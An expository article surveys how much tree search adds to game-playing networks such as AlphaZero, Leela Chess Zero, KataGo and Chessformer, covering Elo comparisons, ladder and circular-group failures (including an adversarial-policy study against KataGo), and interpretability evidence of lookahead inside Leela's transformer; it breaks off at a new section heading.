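Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They tested the open-source Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and other games. Each program played in three ways, and all the versions competed in one tournament.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 MCTS simulations |
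|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero's rating was 478 Elo points higher with 400 search simulations than with its value network alone. At that gap, the searching version should score about 94% against the version without search, counting a draw as half a win. Leela's gap was 440 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 93%.

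These figures understate how much lookahead contributes, because the "value network only" player evaluates the position after every legal move, which is one ply of explicit lookahead. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so this player runs its network about 30 times per turn, while the policy player runs its network once.

If we start from the policy network instead, 400 simulations add 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. Trying every move with the value network accounts for 215 of AlphaZero's points (nearly a third) and 126 of Leela's (just over a fifth). Some of that gain may come from differences between the policy and value outputs, which are trained on different targets, rather than from the extra ply.

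Ruoss and colleagues mainly studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned chess from Stockfish 16, one of the strongest search-based engines. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. The transformer receives a position and a candidate move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning.

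This player also runs its network once for every legal move, but no outside procedure applies the move to the board, so the network itself has to work out even the move's immediate result. The player reached an Elo rating of 2299 in the tournament. Its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2711, which implies an expected score of about 91% for Stockfish against the player.

When the transformer played on Lichess, the program running it helped in two ways. The transformer's input is only the current position, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw. The program therefore checked for this before each move. The transformer also made aimless moves in won positions, because it rated many moves as equally winning and had no memory of its previous plan. When the transformer and Stockfish both gave all of the transformer's top five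 moves a winning chance above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

The paper became known for its transformer's rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which it calls grandmaster level. Against bots, the same transformer was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost games that bots would play on, and the two groups rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. If so, some errors that a search would have caught go unpunished in games against humans.

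### Stronger networks since 2024

The best searchless results now come from an architecture called Chessformer. Monroe and Chalmers described an early version for Leela in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Chessformer's main idea is to adapt the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between squares, to the way chess pieces move. For example, a square at the far end of a bishop's diagonal can matter more to the bishop than the square next to it.

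In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a version of their model with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with 600 search nodes per move. It reached a rating of 2374 with a single forward pass per move, and 2466 when it used its value head to evaluate every legal move. They set the scale by fixing the DeepMind transformer at its earlier rating of 2299, which the single-pass player beat with about 1/56 of the computation.

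AlphaZero with 400 simulations was rated 2470 in the DeepMind tournament, which uses the same reference point. The two programs didn't play each other, but the ratings suggest that a 2026 network with one ply of lookahead is about as strong as AlphaZero was with a modest search.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the network's design. An older convolutional network from the Leela project, with 195 million parameters, reached only 2096 with one pass and 2168 with its value head. A weak result without search may therefore reflect a poor architecture more than a limit on what a forward pass can do.

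The better network also made the full engine stronger. Monroe and colleagues tested each network with Leela's search, and the Chessformer version was rated more than 100 points higher at all three time controls. Without search, when each network chose moves in a single pass, the difference was 278 points. Search probably narrows the gap by correcting some of the weaker network's mistakes, though the many draws between strong engines also reduce the difference in their ratings.

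These networks learned to imitate a search, which differs slightly from learning to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out two mismatches. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to which move a searchless player should choose. The training positions also come from games between players who search, while a searchless player makes different mistakes and so reaches different positions.

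To correct both, they let the single-pass Chessformer play against itself and rewarded it for winning. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 17 points on their rating list, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52% over 1,000 games against the original. That would put it near 2390, the highest single-pass rating among these results. Longer training might add more, but the small gain is little evidence that the wrong training target explains the hundreds of points that search adds.

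All these ratings depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the DeepMind transformers again, this time against Stockfish, and gave the 270-million-parameter model 2505 instead of 2299. It rated the 136-million-parameter model higher, at 2584, although Ruoss and colleagues had found the larger model stronger.

For the same reason, we can't subtract a searchless rating from one on a computer chess rating list. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites one such list from April 2026 that rates Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, both with search, but those ratings come from games against a different set of opponents.

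Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason. Nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournament chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only games away from online play, five wins by Leela's network over one player rated above 2100.

### How much search can training replace?

The benefit of search also depends on how much of it the program does. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured this for a small AlphaZero-style network with 6.3 million parameters, trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs. The same network played Stockfish 13 with five different search budgets.

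| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations bring half of the total gain, and the last 90,000 bring less than a tenth. The network's measured deficit therefore depends on the size of the search it is compared with. It is 800 points against the 100-simulation player and twice that against the largest search. AlphaGo's returns also diminished. Going from one search thread to two added 190 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 89.

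A better-trained network can make up for some missing search. ChessLFM, another chess model from 2026, gains about 310 points from search but takes about 30 times as long per move. In direct play, two of the *CHSM8* models using one forward pass per move still finished 50 to 70 points ahead of it.

Jones (2021) studied this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs and found that a program could reach the same level of performance with less computation in training if it used more during play, and vice versa. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of his data, describes one set of tests in which training always used 64 search nodes per move and only the number used in play varied, so any change in rating came from search during play.

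Jones also found that ratings rise with the logarithm of training computation, at the same rate for every board size, according to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). If search has a logarithmic effect too, we can write the rating as

R = a log₁₀(T) + b log₁₀(S) + c

where T is training computation, S is search computation per move, and a, b and c are constants. Ten times more training adds a points, so the program can cut its search by a factor of 10^(a/b) and keep the same rating. For example, if a were 500 and b were 400, ten times more training would replace about 18 times more search.

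The formula can't hold everywhere. In Braun's results, the gain from a tenfold increase in search fell from 469 points to 137, so b isn't constant over that range. Search also can't be reduced indefinitely, because a program that plays from its network has to run the network at least once per move. And if ratings keep rising only with the logarithm of training, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor again.

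### Search during training and search during play

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search during training, so its rating of 3,055 with search switched off during play is still partly a product of search.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tried to separate these contributions in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns its own model of what will happen and searches with that instead of the game's real rules, which lets it play both board games and Atari video games (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

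Experiments that changed or removed MuZero's search at different stages found that, in most of the environments tested, search helped most during training, by providing better targets for the policy and more informative experience to learn from. Simple, shallow search often worked as well as deeper search. When the program faced new situations without further training, search helped only slightly, and only if the learned model was very accurate.

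Search during play helps much more in Go and chess, where it adds hundreds or thousands of points. One reason may be that AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules, so looking further ahead doesn't add errors about which positions are possible. Another may be that Go and chess have an opponent who looks for the one reply that refutes a move. The MuZero researchers also suspect that many popular test environments don't demand much sophisticated reasoning, in which case a network could learn most of what search would add.

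### Why strength doesn't identify the method

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search algorithm. Their tests support the narrower claim that it approximates the algorithm's evaluations. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzle test appeared in the training data, so the transformer can't have memorised most of the answers. But a network that recognises general patterns would also cope with new positions without looking ahead.

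Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that a deeper network might carry out more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers helped up to a point, as they would if the network looked ahead one layer at a time, but also if it built more complicated patterns out of simple ones. The drop at 4 layers suggests that some of the differences come from how well each network trained.

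Longer forced wins are harder for the single-pass Chessformer. Miłosz and colleagues found that it solved 99.9% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, 92.6% with mate in three and 58.0% with mate in five. Part of the decline occurs because a mate in five requires five correct moves in a row. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, and the network solved 77.2% of mate-in-four puzzles. If the positions reached this way are about as hard as those puzzles, the network found the first move in about 75% of mates in five. The same calculation gives 99% for mates in two.

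This decline would appear if the network could look only a few moves ahead, but also if it relied on patterns and those for long mates were rarer or harder to learn. When the network failed a puzzle, its second choice was the right move 71% of the time, so even a small search comparing its top two moves could correct many of the failures.

Higher accuracy on these puzzles doesn't necessarily mean stronger play either. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone, and its accuracy on their main test rose from 93.9% to 96.8%. But its rating fell by 258 points, and in 1,000 games against the original it won 169 and lost 730. Puzzles always contain a winning idea, while most positions in real games don't, so the retrained network may have played for wins that didn't exist.

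## Positions that networks misjudge without search

Ratings average over many games, so a highly rated network can still badly misjudge one kind of position. The most useful test cases are positions where the correct evaluation depends on following one sequence of moves exactly, and where moving a single stone reverses that evaluation. A rule of thumb that usually works will fail on some of these positions.

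### How a ladder works

In Go, a stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it. Connected stones share their liberties, and the opponent captures a chain of stones once it has none left. In a ladder, the attacker tries to keep a chain down to one liberty:

1. The attacker plays a stone that leaves the chain with one liberty, threatening to capture it.
2. The defender's only way to save the chain is to play on that liberty, which gives the longer chain two liberties.
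3. The attacker fills one of the two, and the chain has to turn to escape.
4. The same exchange repeats, and the chain zigzags diagonally across the board.

At the edge, extending the chain no longer gains a second liberty, so the attacker captures all of it. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the ladder's path, the chain connects to it and gains extra liberties. The attacker can't keep threatening to capture the chain, and the stones that chased it are left weak and scattered. A ladder breaker may be on the far side of the board, yet it determines whether the attacker should start the ladder.

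In a ladder, the chain takes four plies to move one point diagonally. In the Go forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela says a ladder can last up to about 60 moves. But the sequence hardly branches, and a human beginner can usually judge it by tracing the diagonal by eye.

AlphaGo's inputs included the results of a ladder search, and KataGo, another strong Go program, has a hand-written ladder module, so we can infer little about what their networks learned from their skill at ladders. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that many programs without such help struggle with ladders. The mistakes are most common early in training and with little search, but some remain with thousands of simulations per move.

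### Ladders in ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Tian, Ma and colleagues (*ELF OpenGo*, 2019) tested how well it handles ladders by collecting 100 games from an online server for Go programs, taking the decisive ladder position from each, and adding every rotation and reflection.

The program's ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of each training update) stayed fixed, got worse after each cut in the learning rate, and then recovered. The program still made ladder mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

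A made-up example shows why more simulations help only gradually. Suppose a ladder fails after 60 plies, but the network gives every position along the way a value of 0.5 for the attacker. A search that adds one position per simulation and follows only this line reaches the failure, which scores −1, on its 60th simulation. The ladder's mean value is then (59 × 0.5 − 1) / 60, or 0.475, so it still looks good for the attacker. The mean drops below zero only after another 29 simulations end in the same failure. In practice the search needs more simulations than that, because it also uses some on other moves.

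Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks aren't well suited to ladders and memorise specific situations instead. Their test can't confirm this because it measured only the moves the program chose.

### A ladder signal inside Leela Zero

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) examined the internals of Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero with no ladder inputs. (Leela Zero is a different program from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.) Du used only the policy head, without search.

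The test set had 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder, with the attacker to move, but one also contained a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (Du averaged the logarithms of the probabilities.) So a single forward pass can take account of a distant stone, at least in simple ladders.

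Du then located this information with activation patching, copying activations from the board with a breaker into a run on the board without one. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the breaker's full effect on the log probability, enough to cut the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the full effect.

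The signal appears almost as early as it could. Each layer can carry information at most two points in any direction, and in Du's example the breaker's influence needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move. The breaker is therefore about eight points away, and a ladder takes about 32 plies to travel that far. Five layers contain only ten convolutions in sequence. Even if each convolution worked out a full ply, they would cover less than a third of the ladder, so the network must be using some shortcut.

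In another of Du's tests, moving one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder completely changed the network's move probabilities, but channel 118 looked nearly the same. The shortcut seems to be that the channel registers a defender's stone somewhere along the diagonal, and other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder for it to break. The channel affects the network's choice of move, but its information could be entirely about stones already on the board.

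The mechanism also seems to be specific to one of the four diagonals along which ladders can run. The other three appear to have their own early channels with a similar role. How the network computes channel 118 is mostly unexplained. Du identified 154 contributing combinations of layer and channel, but together they accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect.

The network judged ladders much worse when the part already on the board was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the test set. The failure on longer ladders is more revealing, because they have fewer moves left to play and should be easier for a network that follows the ladder step by step. Du attributes this failure to the training games, where long ladders are very rare because players almost never play a ladder out once they know how it ends.

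### Circular groups

Ladders were a known problem, but Wang and colleagues discovered a different one in KataGo by training a second program to beat it. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and even without search it played at about the level of a top-100 European player.

The second program, called an adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. Its tree search worked like AlphaZero's on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it drew moves from KataGo's policy network. This let the adversary find lines of play that work only against KataGo. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary.

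The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate drops sharply only late in the game, often one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
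| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

(In the games without search, KataGo also had the rule against early passing. With that rule and 4,096 simulations, it lost 95.7% of its games.)

More search clearly helps, but very slowly. Increasing the simulations from 4,096 to 10 million, a factor of more than 2,400, still leaves KataGo losing most of its games. At that setting, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows have only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance.

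Humans can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other programs share the weakness. He also beat Leela Zero running 100,000 simulations per move, and other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

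David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties several times and so evaluates the ring as very safe. A network made of local filters has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone along a chain. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round, and the network can't detect that it has returned to where it started.

A reader commenting on Du's post argues that the same thing happens with eyes, which are enclosed empty points. A group with two eyes is safe from capture whatever surrounds it, and this holds almost without exception in the training games. If a network counts one eye twice, it will treat the group as permanently safe.

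Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions in which a single stone made or broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, and then a few channels diverged sharply at layer 26. This links the channels to the weakness but doesn't show that they cause it.

If Wu is right, the network misreads the current board. A player who counted the ring's liberties correctly would see the danger many moves earlier, without searching as far as the capture.

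### When search inherits the network's mistake

The network alone doesn't explain the losses with search, because search is supposed to correct the network's mistakes. But the search gets its evaluations from the same network. If the network evaluates the ring as safe in every position before the capture, searching a few moves further only averages in more evaluations with the same error. The policy head also probably assigns a low probability to moves that defend a group the network evaluates as safe, so the search seldom explores them.

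The games without search are more direct evidence about the network, but we can't tell from a lost game which move or evaluation was at fault. A network can handle almost every position correctly and still often lose. Wang and colleagues built a position that Black can always win by connecting two groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers think this is because Black has to follow the rule every time over many moves. If Black had to respond 20 times, for example, a 97.5% chance of getting each response right would give a 60% chance of winning.

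### Training KataGo on the weakness

In December 2022, the KataGo project began using positions with circular groups as starting points for about 0.08% of its self-play games. Wu chose the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

The original adversary won only 5.9% of its games against a network released in May 2023 when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After this training, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but in the published example game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

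The repair did make the attack harder. Retraining the adversary took about half as much computation as its original training, and the retrained adversary won much less often against the repaired KataGo. Its win rate against the old KataGo also fell, from 97% to 56%. KataGo had learned to handle the first adversary's rings and some similar ones, but it hadn't learned a rule that works for every ring.

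### Checking values in solved games

In Go, researchers can usually identify only a network's obvious mistakes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) proves the answers to local problems about whether a group can survive, which gives an exact standard for judging AlphaZero-like programs. In smaller games, researchers can check the value of whole positions.

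In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value head's outputs with the true result of every legal position. The program played perfectly with search, but its value head evaluated some won positions as lost and vice versa.

The error is squared, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A drawn position can't produce an error above 1, so any error above 1 means that the value has the wrong sign. An error above 3 means that the network valued a won position below −0.73 or a lost position above 0.73. About 4% of positions had errors that large.

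The errors were concentrated in positions that training had rarely or never reached. The average error on unfamiliar positions was 1.44. Answering "draw" every time would have done better, because its error would never exceed 1.

Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine plies, so these failures can't come from very long sequences. The network wasn't too small either, because the large errors disappeared when each training game began from a random position, so that training covered the whole game many times.

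For 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the researchers looked for mistakes by making AlphaZero play the move that its search ranked lowest. This led to positions that were probably rare in training. In 100,000 games of each, they found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Such positions are therefore easy to find, but these counts don't measure how often they occur in normal play.

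Grupen and colleagues say that search masks the errors. A search near the end of a small game can reach finished positions, which it scores by the rules, and strong play also avoids many of the positions that the network evaluates badly. The researchers didn't test how much worse the program plays without search, so we don't know how many of these errors would make it lose a game.

### When the policy and value heads disagree

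In some of the tic-tac-toe positions, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training allows this because its loss function doesn't require the two heads to agree.

To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the value head into a player that looks one ply ahead. If v(a) is the value after move a, this player's probability for the move is

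q(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)), summed over all legal moves b

They then compared AlphaZero's usual move probabilities p with q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the two are identical.

Suppose AlphaZero has two moves and is certain to play the first. If the value head gives them values of 1 and −1, then q is 0.88 for the first move and 0.12 for the second, and the divergence is 0.13. If the values are swapped, the divergence is 2.13.

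The first result isn't zero, even though both heads rank the same move highest, because values between −1 and 1 can't produce extreme probabilities. The effect is larger when there are more moves. With one winning move and six losing ones, perfect values and a policy that is certain of the winning move still give a divergence of 0.59. The average for the misjudged Connect Four positions was 0.975, so part of that divergence may come from the measure itself. The positions in which the two heads gave opposite assessments are stronger evidence.

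The researchers reduced the problem by changing AlphaZero's training. They had it choose some of its training moves with the one-ply value player, and added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions where the value head's outputs differed most. On the misjudged 4×4 positions, the average divergence fell from 1.41 to 0.33 and the average value error from 2.63 to 1.20.

A network that worked out the rest of the game internally and used the result for both outputs shouldn't choose a winning move while predicting a loss. In the positions where this happens, the two heads can't both be relying on the same correct lookahead.

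### Patterns or a short lookahead?

The networks may fail in these positions because they rely on patterns where lookahead is needed, or because they look ahead in a limited way that breaks down on long or unfamiliar sequences. The theory of fixed-depth networks allows either explanation on a board of ordinary size.

Most of the evidence here favours pattern recognition over lookahead. Leela Zero's breaker signal forms too early for the network to have followed the ladder move by move, and the network does worse on ladders that are closer to their end. AlphaZero's large errors in tic-tac-toe depended on how often a position had come up in training. Wang and colleagues also describe programs that occasionally miss a chance to capture a very large group on the next move. One ply of lookahead would be enough to find that capture if the network had counted the liberties correctly.

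The second reading is harder to rule out for circular groups. KataGo's evaluation often drops sharply just before the capture, as it would if the network could look only a move or two ahead. But a network that recognised the pattern of a chain with one liberty left would behave the same way.

A better test would vary the length of a sequence and its frequency in training separately. If the network has a limited lookahead, its errors should increase with the number of moves remaining, even when the sequence is common. If it relies on patterns, its errors should increase as sequences become rarer, even when only a few moves remain. Du's ladders come closest to this test, but their length and rarity changed together.

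The answer may also differ between games and positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports that Leela Chess Zero's network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. A network may also get some positions wrong because its later layers override a correct answer, as happens in some chess puzzles.

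## Future moves inside a chess network

Chess offers more direct evidence on whether a network looks ahead or only recognises patterns. Jenner and colleagues looked for representations of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero's policy network, run without search, and tested whether these affect the move it chooses. Two later studies of the same network examined longer lines, alternative lines, and puzzles that the network gets wrong.

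### Where to look for a future move

The version of Leela in these studies is a transformer with 15 layers. It has a hidden state for each of the 64 squares of the board, much as a language model has one for each token. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Finally, the policy head scores each move using only the hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (its target square).

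Jenner and colleagues therefore hypothesized that if the network scores its immediate move from the states of that move's squares, it may also store information about a later move on the later move's squares. They could test this by comparing those few squares with the rest of the board.

Leela normally receives the last eight positions as input. The researchers wanted to alter positions without inventing a history for each one, so they fine-tuned a copy of the network to ignore the history. The copy was as strong as the original.

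### Choosing puzzles and corruptions

The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation of at least three plies. These studies call each ply a "move", so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

Jenner and colleagues used a tiny version of Leela, with 390,000 parameters, to find the hard puzzles. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

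- The tiny network gave none of the player's moves in the solution more than 10%.
- The full network gave each of them at least 50%.
- The tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is close to forced.

The last condition matters because nobody could predict the third move if it depended on which of several good replies the opponent chose.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were excluded because the tiny network could solve them. The results can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, and the researchers don't claim that it always does. But the selection doesn't guarantee evidence of lookahead, since a network that solved hard puzzles with a large stock of patterns would have passed the same filters.

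For activation patching, the researchers generated a few hundred slightly altered copies of each puzzle. They kept only the corrupted copies that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but lowered the tiny network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. The second condition excluded crude changes, such as placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the winning piece lands on, because those would have affected the tiny network too.

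### One puzzle worked through

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The target squares of the three moves are g6, g6 and h4. The corrupted copy differs from the puzzle only on h6, two squares from h4.

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, patching g6 did the most damage, because the policy head reads the score of the knight move from that square. In the middle layers, it was h4, although the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third move.

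The same sequence appears on average across the whole set. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the corrupted one and the targets of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of about 61 others had the largest effect.

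There was no similar evidence that the network represents the opponent's move, since patching the second move's target square had little effect when no other move shared that square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Either could be true, but lookahead would normally include the opponent's reply, so this is a gap in the evidence.

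Patching also can't show what the network's state at h4 contains. Giving up a knight to set up a rook mate is a familiar tactic, and a network that recognised it might mark h4 as part of the pattern. Similarly, the most important channel for ladders in Leela Zero turned out to register a stone already on the board. To go further, the researchers had to find out where the information at h4 goes.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

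An attention head computes a weight for each pair of squares, which sets how much information one square receives from the other. With 64 squares, each head computes 4,096 weights, and Leela's 360 heads together compute about 1.5 million.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the worked puzzle, this weight carries information from h4 to g6.

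Setting this one number to zero lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the one the network must choose now. The third move's square matters most just before layer 12 and the first move's square dominates after it, which fits that description.

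This weight had a large effect in just over a tenth of the puzzles and mattered less in the rest. The information may take other routes there, or the network may not need it.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. In 22 heads, the weights follow a knight's moves, so each square mostly exchanges information with squares a knight's move away. Another 27 heads follow the bishop's moves, and 29 follow the rook's. If Leela uses these heads to compute the consequences of the third move, blocking the information that leaves that move's target square should have the largest effect in the heads for the piece that will be standing there.

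In the worked puzzle, this would mean blocking information from h4 in the rook heads. The connection between h4 and d4 would stay intact, so that the network could still represent the rook's move and would lose only its consequences. The researchers ran the test on puzzles with more than three moves, so that there were still consequences to work out after the third. The right move's log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

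The effect depends on which piece will arrive on a square. This counts against the simplest kind of pattern recognition, in which the network responds to the overall look of the position. But a detector for rook mates would also have to check the lines a rook attacks along, and it might use the same heads.

### Reading the third move with a probe

To test whether the hidden states identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. The probe starts from the first move's target square, which it can take from Leela's own output, and gives every square *y* a score:

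score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first target)) + c

Here h(y) is the hidden state of square y, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a constant. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probes found the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. The same probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%.

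A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random network preserves enough information about the board to help the probe. The jump from 15% to 92% comes from something Leela learned, but that could include features that narrow down the third move without representing a line of play. For example, a network might learn to mark squares from which a rook could give a dangerous check. In the worked puzzle, h4 might be one of very few such squares, and a probe could pick it out. A stricter comparison would train the probe on a network that has learned a lot about chess but can't solve these puzzles.

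The interventions make this reading less likely, because the probe finds the third move on the same square that patching had identified as important. Together, the probe and the interventions are good evidence that specific future moves can be read from Leela's hidden states and that those states affect its move. They don't show that Leela compares alternatives, since the researchers followed only the one line they knew to be best.

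They also apply mainly to sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. On the other 17%, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 lost its advantage, since zeroing it did less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

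Jenner and colleagues don't explain the algorithm step by step. Researchers have come closer to doing so for networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Lines of five and seven moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. To separate sacrifices from other puzzles, he labelled each puzzle by numbering the squares its moves land on, in order of first use. The worked puzzle is a 112 because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

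The effect of patching the fifth move's square depended strongly on how the last three moves relate to each other:

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| Player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

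The order was the same for the third move in three-move puzzles. L12H12 carries information to the first move's square from the fifth move's square in 11223 puzzles, and from the third move's square in simpler sacrifices. Cruz concludes that the network has learned mechanisms that respond to a relation between moves and work at more than one distance into the future.

This is some of the best evidence that Leela has not simply memorised separate tactical patterns. If it had, there would be no particular reason for one head to handle the same relation at moves one to three and again at moves three to five. However, a few kinds of five-move puzzle don't follow this rule.

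The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth and comes six plies after the move the network has to choose. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe found it only slightly more often than it did in a random network. The rule about relations between moves held only in part. The paper places the seventh move near the network's limit, and the fifth is a safer estimate of how far the network's lookahead reaches in favourable puzzles.

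Cruz's probes could also find the opponent's moves, even though patching had no clear effect. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, the probes were highly accurate for both sides, although the opponent's fourth move was harder to find than the fifth. Nobody has shown how the network uses this information.

Other results suggest that the network uses specialised machinery. L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in those that don't. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head stands out. A general procedure for working through moves wouldn't obviously need different heads for mating attacks and for winning material. Cruz accepts that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on positions absent from its training data, or on chess with slightly altered rules.

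The disagreement may be partly about what "lookahead" means. A mechanism does much of what people mean by looking ahead if it represents a piece on a square it hasn't reached, works out what the piece would attack from there, and uses the result to score the current move. This holds even if the mechanism works only for familiar kinds of tactic. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that the network can chain arbitrary moves together.

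### Two lines at once

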